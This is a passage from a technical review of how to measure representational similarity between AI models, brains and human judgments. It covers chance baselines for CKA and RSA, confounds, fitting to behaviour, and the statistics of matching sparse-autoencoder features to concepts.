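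Chance correction cannot explain the drop, because with 15 million items the chance level is below one in a million. An overlap of 0.008 is small, but it is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The vision and language models agreed about as well as before only when k grew in proportion to the collection, to 1% of the items.

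Shi and colleagues reply that using a larger collection with the same k compares the models over shorter distances, so the drop is at least partly due to a change of scale. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding. Both imply that the original scores measure agreement about the nearest 1% of items and provide little information about finer distinctions.

One result suggests some agreement between language and vision models even within a class. Koepke and colleagues gave language models long descriptions of ImageNet photographs and used representational similarity analysis to compare the models' representations with those of a vision model. For photographs of the same class, such as one breed of dog, the similarity was 77% to 85% of that between two vision models. Across all the photographs, it was only 51% to 58%.

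The evidence on newer models is mixed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier trend when capability was measured with reasoning and knowledge tests. With tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued for neighbour overlap, but not for calibrated CKA or calibrated representational similarity analysis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models, including with calibrated neighbour overlap, if the captions are informative enough. Short captions may therefore explain part of the levelling off. In that study, too, vision and language models remained far less similar to each other than models of the same kind were.

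### From models to people

All these calibrated comparisons are between models. Two models can become more alike because they are trained on similar internet data, without either representing concepts more as people do.

Huh and colleagues offer some evidence that models resemble people. They show that language models arrange colour words much as a standard map of human colour perception arranges the colours. But they compare plots of 20 colours after rotating and rescaling each arrangement to fit the human one, and such fitting produces some resemblance by chance.

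Width matters for human data too. The embedding that Du and colleagues fitted to people's odd-one-out choices gives each of 1,854 objects 66 numbers. For two unrelated representations with widths d₁ and d₂, the chance level of CKA is about

√{[d₁ / (n + d₁)] × [d₂ / (n + d₂)]}

If a model had 4,096 independent units, its chance level of similarity to an unrelated 66-dimensional embedding would be 0.15 for all the objects and 0.57 for a sample of 128. Correlated units would lower both values, but researchers using few objects could still mistake a wide model for a human-like one.

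Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with recordings of human brain activity. They compared two vision networks with people's brain responses to THINGS images, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields. The data for each method came from three people. As controls, they repeated the comparison with shuffled brain responses and with random numbers.

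Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers, and shuffling the real responses lowered it only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was about zero in both controls. With the correct pairing, it was positive but small for fMRI, and zero for MEG. Debiased CKA also reproduced an earlier finding that early network layers best match early visual areas of the brain and later layers match later areas.

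Differences in size between brain areas can also produce false results. The fMRI data covered 720 images, with an average of 997 measurement points in the primary visual cortex and 112 in a face-selective area of the left hemisphere. By the same formula, random data would have a CKA with a very wide random layer of about 0.76 at the first size and 0.37 at the second. A researcher could conclude that the network resembles the primary visual cortex more than the face area when the only difference is the number of measurement points.

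Murphy and colleagues tested only two networks, so their results don't show whether larger models match the brain better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors that Huh and colleagues consider important, such as scale, also predict similarity to brain activity. A positive correlation between scale and similarity would support the Platonic hypothesis only if it remained after correcting for the greater width and depth of larger models.

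## Does a good fit show that the concepts are shared?

Similarity that remains after correcting for chance, width and depth shows that two systems are related, but not why. The model may match people only because researchers adjusted it to human data. It may respond to something that tends to accompany the concept people use, rather than to the concept itself. Or the test may contain so few difficult comparisons that most models pass it.

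### How researchers fit a model to human choices

Most of the odd-one-out scores reported so far come from networks' unmodified activations. A network might contain the information people rely on but give it too little weight. To allow for this, researchers multiply every item's activations by the same table of weights, W, and adjust W until the resulting similarities predict human choices as well as possible.

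Suppose a network has one unit for metal and one for furnishings, and represents a knife as (2, 0), a candelabra as (2, 1) and a table as (0, 3). The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 4 for knife and candelabra, 3 for candelabra and table, and 0 for knife and table, so the table is the odd one out. If people usually choose the knife, fitting can halve the metal unit's values. The similarities then become 1, 3 and 0, which makes the knife the odd one out.

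The fitting procedure works with probabilities. Each item in a triplet gets a value v = exp(s/T), where s is the similarity of the other two items. The temperature T controls how evenly the choices spread over the three items. The probability that item 1 is the odd one out is its share of the total:

The probability of choosing the first option is P₁ = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + v₃). With T = 1, halving the metal unit raises the probability of choosing the knife from 0.27 to 0.84. Training adjusts W to make the observed human choices as probable as possible.

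A full W can also mix units, making each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones. For a layer of 1,024 units, W has more than a million entries, so researchers add a penalty for large changes and test the result on images they didn't use for fitting.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted twenty vision networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgments. The table gives the accuracy of four of these networks on new images.

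| | Before fitting | One weight per unit | Full W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

Fitting narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the twenty networks from 16.8 points to 8.9, and afterwards no network was significantly better than all the others. The two best have little in common. CLIP ResNet-50 is a convolutional network trained with captions, and ViT-L/16 is a transformer trained with category labels.

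Avitan and Golan describe several fitted networks as close to the human ceiling, which they put at 67.8%. With chance at one third, fitting moves the best network from 59% to 76% of the way from chance to that ceiling. This is a large improvement, but about a quarter of the distance remains.

### Can the best fit identify the right model?

With human data, nobody knows which network is really most like people, so nobody can check whether the best-fitting one is the right answer. Avitan and Golan replaced the people with networks, which makes the right answer known:

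1. Fit one network to the human choices, and set its temperature so that its answers vary as much as people's do.
2. Draw synthetic answers from this network for new triplets.
3. Fit all twenty networks to the synthetic answers from scratch, including the one that produced them.
4. Check whether the source predicts held-out synthetic answers better than the other nineteen.

They repeated this 30 times for each network, which gave 600 simulations for each dataset size. Picking a network at random would identify the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand training triplets, the best-fitting network was the source in less than 20% of simulations. The figure was still below 50% with 100,000 triplets and below 80% with 4.2 million, about as many as THINGS contains.

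The mistakes were systematic. CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first on data from other networks, while four networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Differences in the number of weights do not explain this, since recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every network to 500 features.

Broader properties of a network were also hard to identify. With ten more networks in the comparison, the best-fitting network had the right kind of architecture, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3% of cases at the largest size. With two kinds, random picking would be right at least half the time, so the chance-corrected score is at most (0.703 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 41%. The best-fitting network had the right type of training objective, out of three, in 73.7% of cases, which gives a corrected score of at most 61%.

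Before fitting, the dissimilarity tables of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved all of them towards the human pattern, which raised the correlations between them. Networks that changed a lot were the hardest to recover, probably because such a network must relearn a large transformation from limited data, while a rival that starts closer to the human pattern needs a smaller one. CLIP ResNet-50 changed the least of the twenty networks.

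A low rank is not conclusive either. EfficientNet-B7, NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-V2 were among the four worst predictors of human choices, but other models often beat them even on data that these three networks had generated. If people represented objects as one of these networks does, up to a linear transformation, the same analysis could still favour CLIP.

Restricting W makes the source easier to identify but lowers the accuracy of the predictions. Avitan and Golan found this trade-off at every level of flexibility they tried, from no fitting to a full W. Their percentages apply to one task and one set of candidates. The problem is harder in real studies, because the human representation is not among the candidates.

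### The case for fitting

Defenders of fitting can point out that people differ from one another. If two people weight colour and shape differently, a comparison without reweighting could lead us to conclude that they do not share concepts. It would be unreasonable to demand a closer match from a model than we find between people. Avitan and Golan accept this argument, and add that in applications such as brain-computer interfaces an accurate prediction is useful whatever mechanism produces it.

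If differences between people justify fitting, it is natural to compare a model's score with how well one person predicts another under the same procedure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 47 vision models, using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With a linear map fitted from model to brain, the best models matched or exceeded the person-to-person level in almost every visual area. RSA, which involves no such fitting, gave no similar sign that models had reached that level.

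A model can predict a person's brain activity better than another person's brain does without being more similar to that brain. Scans of the second person contain measurement noise and a model's activations do not, so the model has an advantage as a predictor. Very different models can also predict brain activity equally well. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine networks with a brain area involved in object recognition. Once trained and fitted, all nine predicted its activity well.

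Höfling and colleagues therefore add a stricter requirement. For each brain area, they measure how similar its activity is to that of every visual area in another person. This pattern of similarities hardly varies between people, so a model layer that corresponds to the area should reproduce it. Even top-ranked models often failed to do so, and models with equivalent scores for a single area differed sharply on this test. The researchers conclude that conventional scores may be enough for choosing a predictive tool, but that a claim about shared computation needs more evidence.

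The choice of measure also affects how closely similarity scores agree with behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that linear predictivity, the usual fitted score in neuroscience, agreed only moderately with behavioural comparisons. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which compare the overall arrangement of the items, agreed more closely and also distinguished trained networks from untrained ones well.

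### When another property produces the match

Avoiding fitting doesn't remove the problem of confounds, which are properties that vary together with the concept of interest. Take the cat, dog, wolf and candelabra from the RSA example, and suppose someone adds a single coloured pixel to each picture, in column 0 for the cat, 2 for the dog, 5 for the wolf and 13 for the candelabra. A network that registers only the pixel's column gives these distances:

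| Pair | Distance between pixels | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 2 |
| Dog and wolf | 3 | 3 |
| Cat and wolf | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf and candelabra | 8 | 8 |
| Dog and candelabra | 11 | 9 |
| Cat and candelabra | 13 | 10 |

The order is the same in both columns, so Spearman's correlation is 1, compared with 0.94 for the toy network that processed the animals. Shuffling does not reveal the problem, because only the correct pairing gives a correlation of 1, so the pixel network gets the smallest p-value that four items allow. Swapping the pixels of the cat and the candelabra lowers the pixel network's correlation with people to 0.03.

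Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, created this situation with real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary pictures from ten categories, and another on the same pictures with an added pixel whose position gave away the category. The second copy classified perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it. When the researchers put the pixels for similar categories close together, the RSA score between the two copies was nearly as high as the score between two networks trained on ordinary pictures. With other arrangements, the score was much lower.

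The same result held for recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network that had learned to recognise the objects did.

In both experiments the researchers placed the pixels or patches according to the target system's own similarities, and such a match is unlikely to occur by coincidence in natural images. For a comparison with human visual cortex, they placed the pixels using only the category hierarchy. Pixels for animate things went near the bottom of the picture and those for inanimate things near the top, with further subdivisions for humans and animals, and for faces and bodies. A network trained on these images matched the human data as well as a normally trained one did, while a network trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Texture or colour could have the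 same effect if it follows the hierarchy.

The experiments show that a high RSA score can come from the wrong features, but, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that this has happened in any particular study. Dujmović and colleagues also discuss the philosophical reply that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On that view, two systems with the same table of distances represent the items in the same way by definition. But the pixel network's match disappeared when the researchers removed the pixels, so even on this view the match holds only for a particular set of pictures.

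Fitted scores have confounds too. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used macaque recordings from the Brain-Score benchmark. Each of 168 image pairs showed the same object in the same pose on two backgrounds. When the network and the monkey had seen different backgrounds, the network's predictions of the monkey's brain activity got worse by more than half. Much of the score therefore does not measure object recognition, although researchers often interpret it that way. The drop alone does not show that the network differs from the monkey, because even a perfect model would do worse when the backgrounds differed if the monkey's neurons also respond to backgrounds.

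A low RSA score also does not prove that two systems compute different things. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks learned either simple features or a harder one, such as whether a sum is odd or even. Under RSA, two networks that both computed the harder feature could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple ones.

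### Removing concreteness from language models

Researchers can test a suspected confound by removing it from the model and measuring how much of the match remains. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) did this with concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive ("table" is concrete, while "justice" is abstract).

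The researchers chose 40 German nouns with related meanings but different degrees of concreteness. These form 9,880 triplets, which 40 people divided among themselves, picking the odd one out in each. Every two words appear together in 38 triplets, and their similarity is the share of those triplets in which the person picked the third word as the odd one out. The researchers compared these similarities with the word embeddings of five older language models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec.

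To remove concreteness, they trained a regression on several hundred other words to predict a word's embedding from its concreteness rating. They then subtracted the prediction from the embedding of each of the 40 nouns and repeated the RSA. The correlation with people fell by 20.6% on average. For word2vec it fell by 26%, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling in the same way never lowered a correlation by more than 7.6%, which gives a baseline for the effect of the removal itself.

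Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness drives the agreement between people and models. It does matter more than the other properties, but about four fifths of the average correlation remained without it. Another way to control for concreteness leaves even more. If r(m, h), r(m, c) and r(h, c) are the correlations between the tables for model, people and concreteness, the partial correlation is

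[r(m, h) − r(m, c) × r(h, c)] / √{[1 − r(m, c)²] × [1 − r(h, c)²]}

With the study's reported values for word2vec (0.53, 0.28 and 0.53), this gives about 0.47. Neither method is complete, since the regression removes only what varies linearly with concreteness.

Removing concreteness also does not settle whether it is a confound or a shared concept. Iaia and colleagues consider it shared, because neither the models' training nor the human task mentioned it. But removing concreteness also removes whatever correlates with it. For these nouns, concreteness correlated at 0.93 with ratings of how easily a word brings an image to mind. Removing those ratings also changed the match for four of the five models, though by less.

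### When the test items make models look alike

Suppose a test has ten pictures from each of ten categories, so that 450 of its 4,950 pairs are from the same category. In two models, the dissimilarity averages 0.2 for pairs from the same category and 1 for all other pairs. Each model's values vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other model's. The two tables of dissimilarities still correlate at about 0.84, although the expected correlation within any one category is 0.

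*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports this effect in real vision models. When the pictures covered many categories, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. The paper attributes this to small models lacking the capacity to represent anything beyond the categories, which every competent classifier must learn. When the pictures showed only breeds of dog, differences between architectures became visible.

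Koepke and colleagues found that language and vision models agree relatively well within a class, but they expressed that agreement as a share of the similarity between two vision models. If vision models agree less with each other within a class, that share can be high even when the agreement between language and vision models is low.

Difficulty can hide differences between models in the same way, as the full title of *Trivial or impossible* (2021) suggests ("dichotomous data difficulty masks model differences"). If every model gets the same 50 of 100 images right and the same 40 wrong, only the other ten can distinguish the models. Two models that are each right on five of these ten, independently of each other, will have the same result on 95 of the 100 images on average. Their accuracy is 55%, so the expected overlap is 0.505, and their error consistency is (0.95 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505)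 = 0.90. This high consistency comes entirely from the images on which all models behave alike, which the correction for accuracy does not take into account.

### Choosing items on which models disagree

Avitan and Golan recommend choosing items for which rival models predict different answers. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of random triplets, and people agree with model A on 45% of those, with model B on 35% and with neither on 20%. In 1,000 random triplets, A is expected to match people's answers on 45 of the disputed triplets and B on 35, a lead of only about 1.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In 1,000 triplets on which the models disagree, the expected result is 450 to 350, a lead of 3.6 standard deviations. But such triplets are unusual, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how often either model agrees with people in general.

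Researchers can also create new images for this purpose. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with models that predict neurons' responses to natural images well, then alter images along the directions that a model associates with a neuron's response. A model that relied on a confound in the original photographs is likely to mispredict responses to the altered ones.

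Testing transfer to new conditions is useful for the same reason. The pixel networks failed when the pixel was removed, and the background swap revealed a dependence that ordinary held-out images had not. Held-out images from the same collection usually contain the same confounds, so success on them mainly shows that a model has not memorised the answers.

### Interventions on the representation

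A more direct test changes a concept inside one system and checks whether the corresponding change has the same effect in another. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, developed such tests for pairs of AI models. They train an SAE for each model, with the same number of features in both, and distinguish two properties. If x and y are the two models' activations for the same picture, E₁ and E₂ the encoders and D₂ the second decoder, then

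- translation means that D₂(E₁(x)) ≈ y, so the first model's features can rebuild the second model's activations
- concept consistency means that E₁(x) ≈ E₂(y), so the same features are active in both models.

Translation between two models can work perfectly even when they use different features for the same concept. Suppose features 12 and 40 both stand for "dog" in each model's decoder, but the first model's encoder always uses 12 and the second's always uses 40. Translation works because either feature rebuilds a dog. But switching off feature 12 removes dogs from the first model and has no effect on the second.

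Their benchmark, InterVenchA, includes interventions of this kind. In one test, the researchers find the features that carry ten ImageNet classes in one model and switch off the same features in a second model. The score is the share of the targeted ability that disappears multiplied by the share of the other abilities that remains. If the second model loses 80% of its ability to recognise the ten classes and keeps 90% of its other abilities, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

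The table shows average scores for three vision models, depending on what the SAEs' training rewarded besides rebuilding each model's own activations.

| Training also rewards | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

SAEs without any alignment reach a translation score of 0.14, so that is the baseline. Training for concept consistency did not improve on it. Training for translation improved consistency slightly, but far less than training for consistency directly. A linear map that predicts one system from another is a form of translation, so these results are another reason not to infer shared concepts from a good fit.

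The way researchers compute the features can also hide a failure. A crosscoder, a related method, adds the two models' encoder outputs together to get one shared list of features. Its consistency score was 0.79 with this list and 0.00 when each encoder was used alone.

Dhimoila and colleagues checked their benchmark against human judgment. Participants saw the images that most activate a feature in one model, then chose which of two other sets came from the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features that scored well on alignment as for features from SAEs without alignment training, and 1.5 times as high as for features that scored badly. If participants could only guess for the SAEs without alignment training, these odds correspond to about 73% correct for the well-aligned features and 65% for the badly aligned ones. The benchmark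 thus tracks something people can perceive, but it compares models with each other and does not test whether people use the same features.

The concreteness study changed only the models. Researchers cannot remove a concept from a person's mind, so a matching experiment with people would have to change the items or the task. It could, for example, use nouns that are all equally concrete. If concreteness accounts for part of the agreement, the correlation between people and unaltered models should be lower for these nouns than for a set that varies in concreteness but is otherwise similar.

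## What a claim about one feature and one concept has to beat

The most common claim in interpretability is about a single part of a model. For example, a researcher reports that feature 12 of an SAE stands for "dog" because it is active on items that people labelled "dog" and mostly inactive on the rest. If the researcher picked feature 12 in advance, the agreement expected by chance depends on how many items are labelled "dog" and how often the feature is active. If the researcher picked it as the best match among thousands of features, the agreement expected by chance is higher, because a few of them will match any list of labels fairly well by luck.

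### Measures of overlap

Most matching measures first turn activations into yes-or-no values, for example by counting a feature as active when its value is above zero. They then describe the match with three counts: hits (feature active, concept present), false alarms (feature active, concept absent) and misses (feature inactive, concept present).

- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits / (hits + misses)
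- F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)
- intersection over union (IoU) = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. It ranks features in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random item with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random item without it.

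Suppose a share p of the items contain the concept, and a feature is active on a random share q of them. With many items, the measures come out as follows:

| | Random feature | p = 2%, q = 2% | p = 2%, always active | p = 50%, always active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Precision | p | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Recall | q | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 2pq / (p + q) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
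| IoU | pq / (p + q − pq) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An F1 of 0.67 is therefore impressive for a rare concept but worthless for one that occurs in half the items. Correcting F1 with the chance level in the table gives exactly Cohen's kappa. In the earlier table of 100 candelabra images, with two hits, four false alarms and four misses, F1 is 4/12 = 0.33 and its chance level is 0.06. The corrected score is (0.33 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.29, which equals κ.

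The AUROC has the same chance level for every concept, but it can be high even when most of a feature's activations are false positives. If 20 of 1,000 images show a candelabra and a feature is active on all 20 and on 49 others, its AUROC is 0.975. Yet only 29% of the images that activate it show a candelabra, and its F1 is 0.45.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures for weaknesses of this kind. The researchers took features with a good label and made the label worse, either by randomly deleting half of its occurrences or by adding random ones until their number doubled. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Only F1, IoU, cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Precision and recall each failed one, and so did the AUROC, whether the feature was used to predict the concept or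 the concept to predict the feature. For a feature active on exactly the 100 images out of 10,000 that show a concept, deleting half of the labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 but the AUROC only from 1 to 0.997.

Whether a measure passes can also depend on how the items are chosen. Pearson correlation passed on a random sample but failed when half the items were those that activated the feature most strongly, a common way to sample in auto-interpretability studies.

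### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made this kind of matching systematic for vision networks. They used images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Each unit went through four steps:

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations.
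2. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, and mark the regions above that level.
3. Calculate the IoU between these regions and the regions labelled with each concept.
4. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is above the chance level. With q = 0.005, the formula in the table gives a chance level below 0.005, whatever share of the images the concept covers. The ceiling can also be low. If a concept fills 5% of the image area, a unit that marks only 0.5% can cover at most a tenth of it, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.1. An IoU of 0.04 is then 37% of the way from chance to the ceiling, compared with only 4% for a concept that fills 0.5% of the area, where the ceiling is 1.

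These chance levels assume that a random unit is equally likely to be active anywhere in the image. A unit that responded to the top edge of every picture would overlap with "sky" far more than the formula predicts, even though it doesn't detect sky. Pairing each activation map with the labels of a different image would give a fairer baseline, because it preserves where the unit tends to be active.

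Bau and colleagues used a different baseline to test whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They took a layer of 256 units and rotated its space of activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted to undo it would classify images exactly as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This supports the claim that the network's concepts tend to line up with its units. The random mixtures still had detectors for a fifth as many concepts, so the baseline for this count is above zero.

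### The best of 73,728 random features

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how running many tests without correction produces false matches. It replaces all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, then compares many directions in the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Several directions pass the usual 5% significance level, as about one in 20 would by luck. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had run so many tests.

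SAEs offer far more candidates. The one that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma has 73,728 features, and they warn that some features in a dictionary this large will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. We can use the binomial distribution to roughly estimate how strong those correlations will be.

Take 100 items, 50 with the concept and 50 without, and suppose each feature is active or inactive on each item according to a coin flip. The probability that one feature matches the labels on at least 71 items is

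[C(100, 71) + C(100, 72) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ = 0.000016

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 100. Multiplying by 73,728 gives 1.2, so about one feature should reach 71 or more even though none has anything to do with the concept.

Suppose the best feature of a real SAE matches the concept on 80 of the 100 items. Its corrected score is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.60 if the baseline is a coin flip, but (80 − 71) / (100 − 71) = 0.31 if the baseline is what the search would find by luck. A match this good is still very unlikely to arise by luck, since the chance that any of the 73,728 coin-flip features reaches 80 is about 1 in 24,000. A match on 75 items would be enough for significance at the 5% level.

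More items shrink the problem quickly. With n items, the best of 73,728 coin-flip features matches on a share of about 0.5 + 2.1/√n:

| Items | Best random match | Corrected score for a match of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 0.58 |

The calculation makes two assumptions that don't hold for real features. The first is that each feature is active half the time. In the SAE from Korznikov and colleagues, only about 0.2% of features are active at once. If each feature were active on a random 0.2% of items, the best feature would usually match the concept on only 53 of the 100 items, because nearly all features would be inactive on nearly every item. A feature that counts as active whenever any word in a long text triggers it is active much more often, so the right chance level can lie anywhere between 53 and the level calculated for features active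 half the time.

The second assumption is that features are independent. Real SAEs contain many near-duplicates, which give the researcher fewer separate chances. If the 73,728 features were ten copies each of 7,373 different ones, the typical best match would fall from 71 to 68.

### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

Shuffling the concept labels among the items, while leaving the activations unchanged, makes both assumptions unnecessary. The researcher repeats the whole search after every shuffle and records only the best score, as in null calibration over layers.

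Each shuffle applies one new order of labels to all features, so every feature keeps its own rate of activity, and features that tend to be active together still are. Brain researchers have long used this method for images with many thousands of measurement points. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to record the maximum over the image for each shuffle, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* shuffles whole images to preserve the dependence between points.

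The older Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 73,728 features, this gives 0.05 / 73,728 = 0.0000007, which again requires 75 matches for independent coin flips. The correction is too strict when features are correlated, as *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* points out in comparing it with shuffling, which adapts to the correlations.

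The search on shuffled data must include everything the researcher tried on the real data. Bau and colleagues compared 256 units with 1,197 concepts, which makes 306,432 pairs for one layer. To test whether the best pair is better than luck, the researcher has to search all of these pairs again after each shuffle. Trying several activation cut-offs or layers multiplies the number of comparisons.

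The method takes little compute because the model does not have to run again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

### Scoring the winner on new items

A simpler solution is to choose the feature on one set of items and score it on another. Among coin-flip features, the best one matched 71 items out of 100 only by luck. On 100 new items its expected score is 50, like that of any other coin-flip feature, so the chance level is 50% no matter how many features the researcher searched.

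Held-out items also give a better estimate of how good a real match is, because subtracting the search's high threshold can make a good match look poor, as with the search over layers. If the feature from the example matches on 80 of 100 new items, its corrected score is 0.60, and the correction for the search, which gave 0.31, is no longer needed. The 95% interval for the match rate runs from about 71% to 87%, or from 0.42 to 0.73 after chance correction.

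This protection disappears if the researcher tries many features on the new items and reports the best. It is also weaker if the two sets contain near-copies of each other's items, such as passages from the same document.

Held-out items are also relevant to the warning from Korznikov and colleagues. SAEs with random directions scored 0.69 on the sparse probing test, for which Karvonen and colleagues choose the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. If the score comes from examples not used to choose the feature, luck in the search cannot explain it, because a feature chosen by luck would score about 0.5 on new examples. In that case, the random directions must carry information about the concepts.

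### Bird attributes and everyday objects

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models. They compared the features with human labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and for 80 kinds of everyday object. Because an SAE may split one concept over several features, they also matched each label with up to three features together. They picked the best feature, set aside the items it accounted for, and repeated this on the remaining items until F1 stopped improving.

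Matching a concept to a group of features makes chance matches more likely, since 4,096 features can form over 11 billion groups of three. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same matching on an SAE with random weights and subtracted its score. The random SAE's score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 features, so without the subtraction a large SAE would look more interpretable merely because it is large. On everyday objects, with groups of up to ten features, one SAE design scored 0.34 above the random SAE with 256 features and 0.40 above it with 2,048.

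The vision model in this baseline is still trained, so a random feature is a random mixture of learned activations and may carry real information about birds. The gain over the baseline therefore measures what training the SAE added. Klotz and colleagues chose and scored the features on the same images, and only a test with shuffled labels or held-out images would show how much of the random SAE's score is due to chance.

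They also estimated a ceiling by training a simple classifier for each label on the vision model's full output. All the SAEs scored well below this ceiling on bird attributes, so the model holds more information about these attributes than the matched features capture.

A feature can match a label well and still respond to something else. The feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four pictures related to tennis, one of which showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a spotted breast. Their score is

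(change in activity for the added attribute) − (change in activity for the removed attribute)

where activity is the share of pictures in which at least one matched feature is active. If the features for "spotted" go from 20% to 70% and those for "solid" from 70% to 30%, the score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Random SAEs scored close to zero.

On the bird pictures, SAEs with better matches tended to score better on this test. But for one common design, larger SAEs matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. On everyday objects, how well a group of features matched the labels was almost unrelated to how well it responded to the edits, and for single features the relationship was negative. The edits have an error rate of up to about 10% for the birds, but that cannot explain why the two scores move in opposite directions.

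### Protein features

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, matched features to concepts in a protein language model. Their SAEs turned the 320 units of each layer into 10,240 features, and they took 433 concepts, such as binding sites, from a public database. Testing every pair at five activation cut-offs makes about 22 million comparisons per layer. To guard against chance matches, they searched on 25,000 proteins and counted a match only if its F1 was also above 0.5 on another 25,000.

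Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer passed, compared with at most 46 of the original units. But there were 32 times as many features as units, so this comparison needs a baseline too. At best, 25% of features and 14% of units passed. The range of concepts is stronger evidence for the SAEs, because their features covered up to 143 concepts and the units only 15.

Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall because many concepts cover long stretches of a protein. Their adjusted recall counts a stretch as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. One feature, active at just two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long, had an ordinary recall of 0.011 but an adjusted recall of 1.

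The change also raises the chance level. A feature active on a random 1% of amino acids would be active at least once in a stretch of 300 with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95. For rare concepts, low precision keeps this random feature's F1 low. Its F1 is 0.04 if the concept covers 2% of amino acids, and could exceed 0.5 only if the concept covers more than a third of them. But a feature with a perfect adjusted score may represent a short pattern inside the domain rather than the whole domain.

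Another baseline used new SAEs trained on the protein model after its weights had been shuffled. Hundreds of their features matched single amino acids, but none matched a database concept. A random model apparently preserves information about the individual amino acids in its input, as random language models do with single words, but does not combine it into representations of binding sites.

Missing labels lower the highest score a feature can get. One feature was active on a protein without the expected label, and a second database confirmed that the label should have been there. If a fifth of a concept's true occurrences lack a label, even a perfect feature has a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

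### Which baseline each claim needs

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| One model agrees with people more than another on the same test | None for the order; guessing and the human ceiling for the size of the gap |
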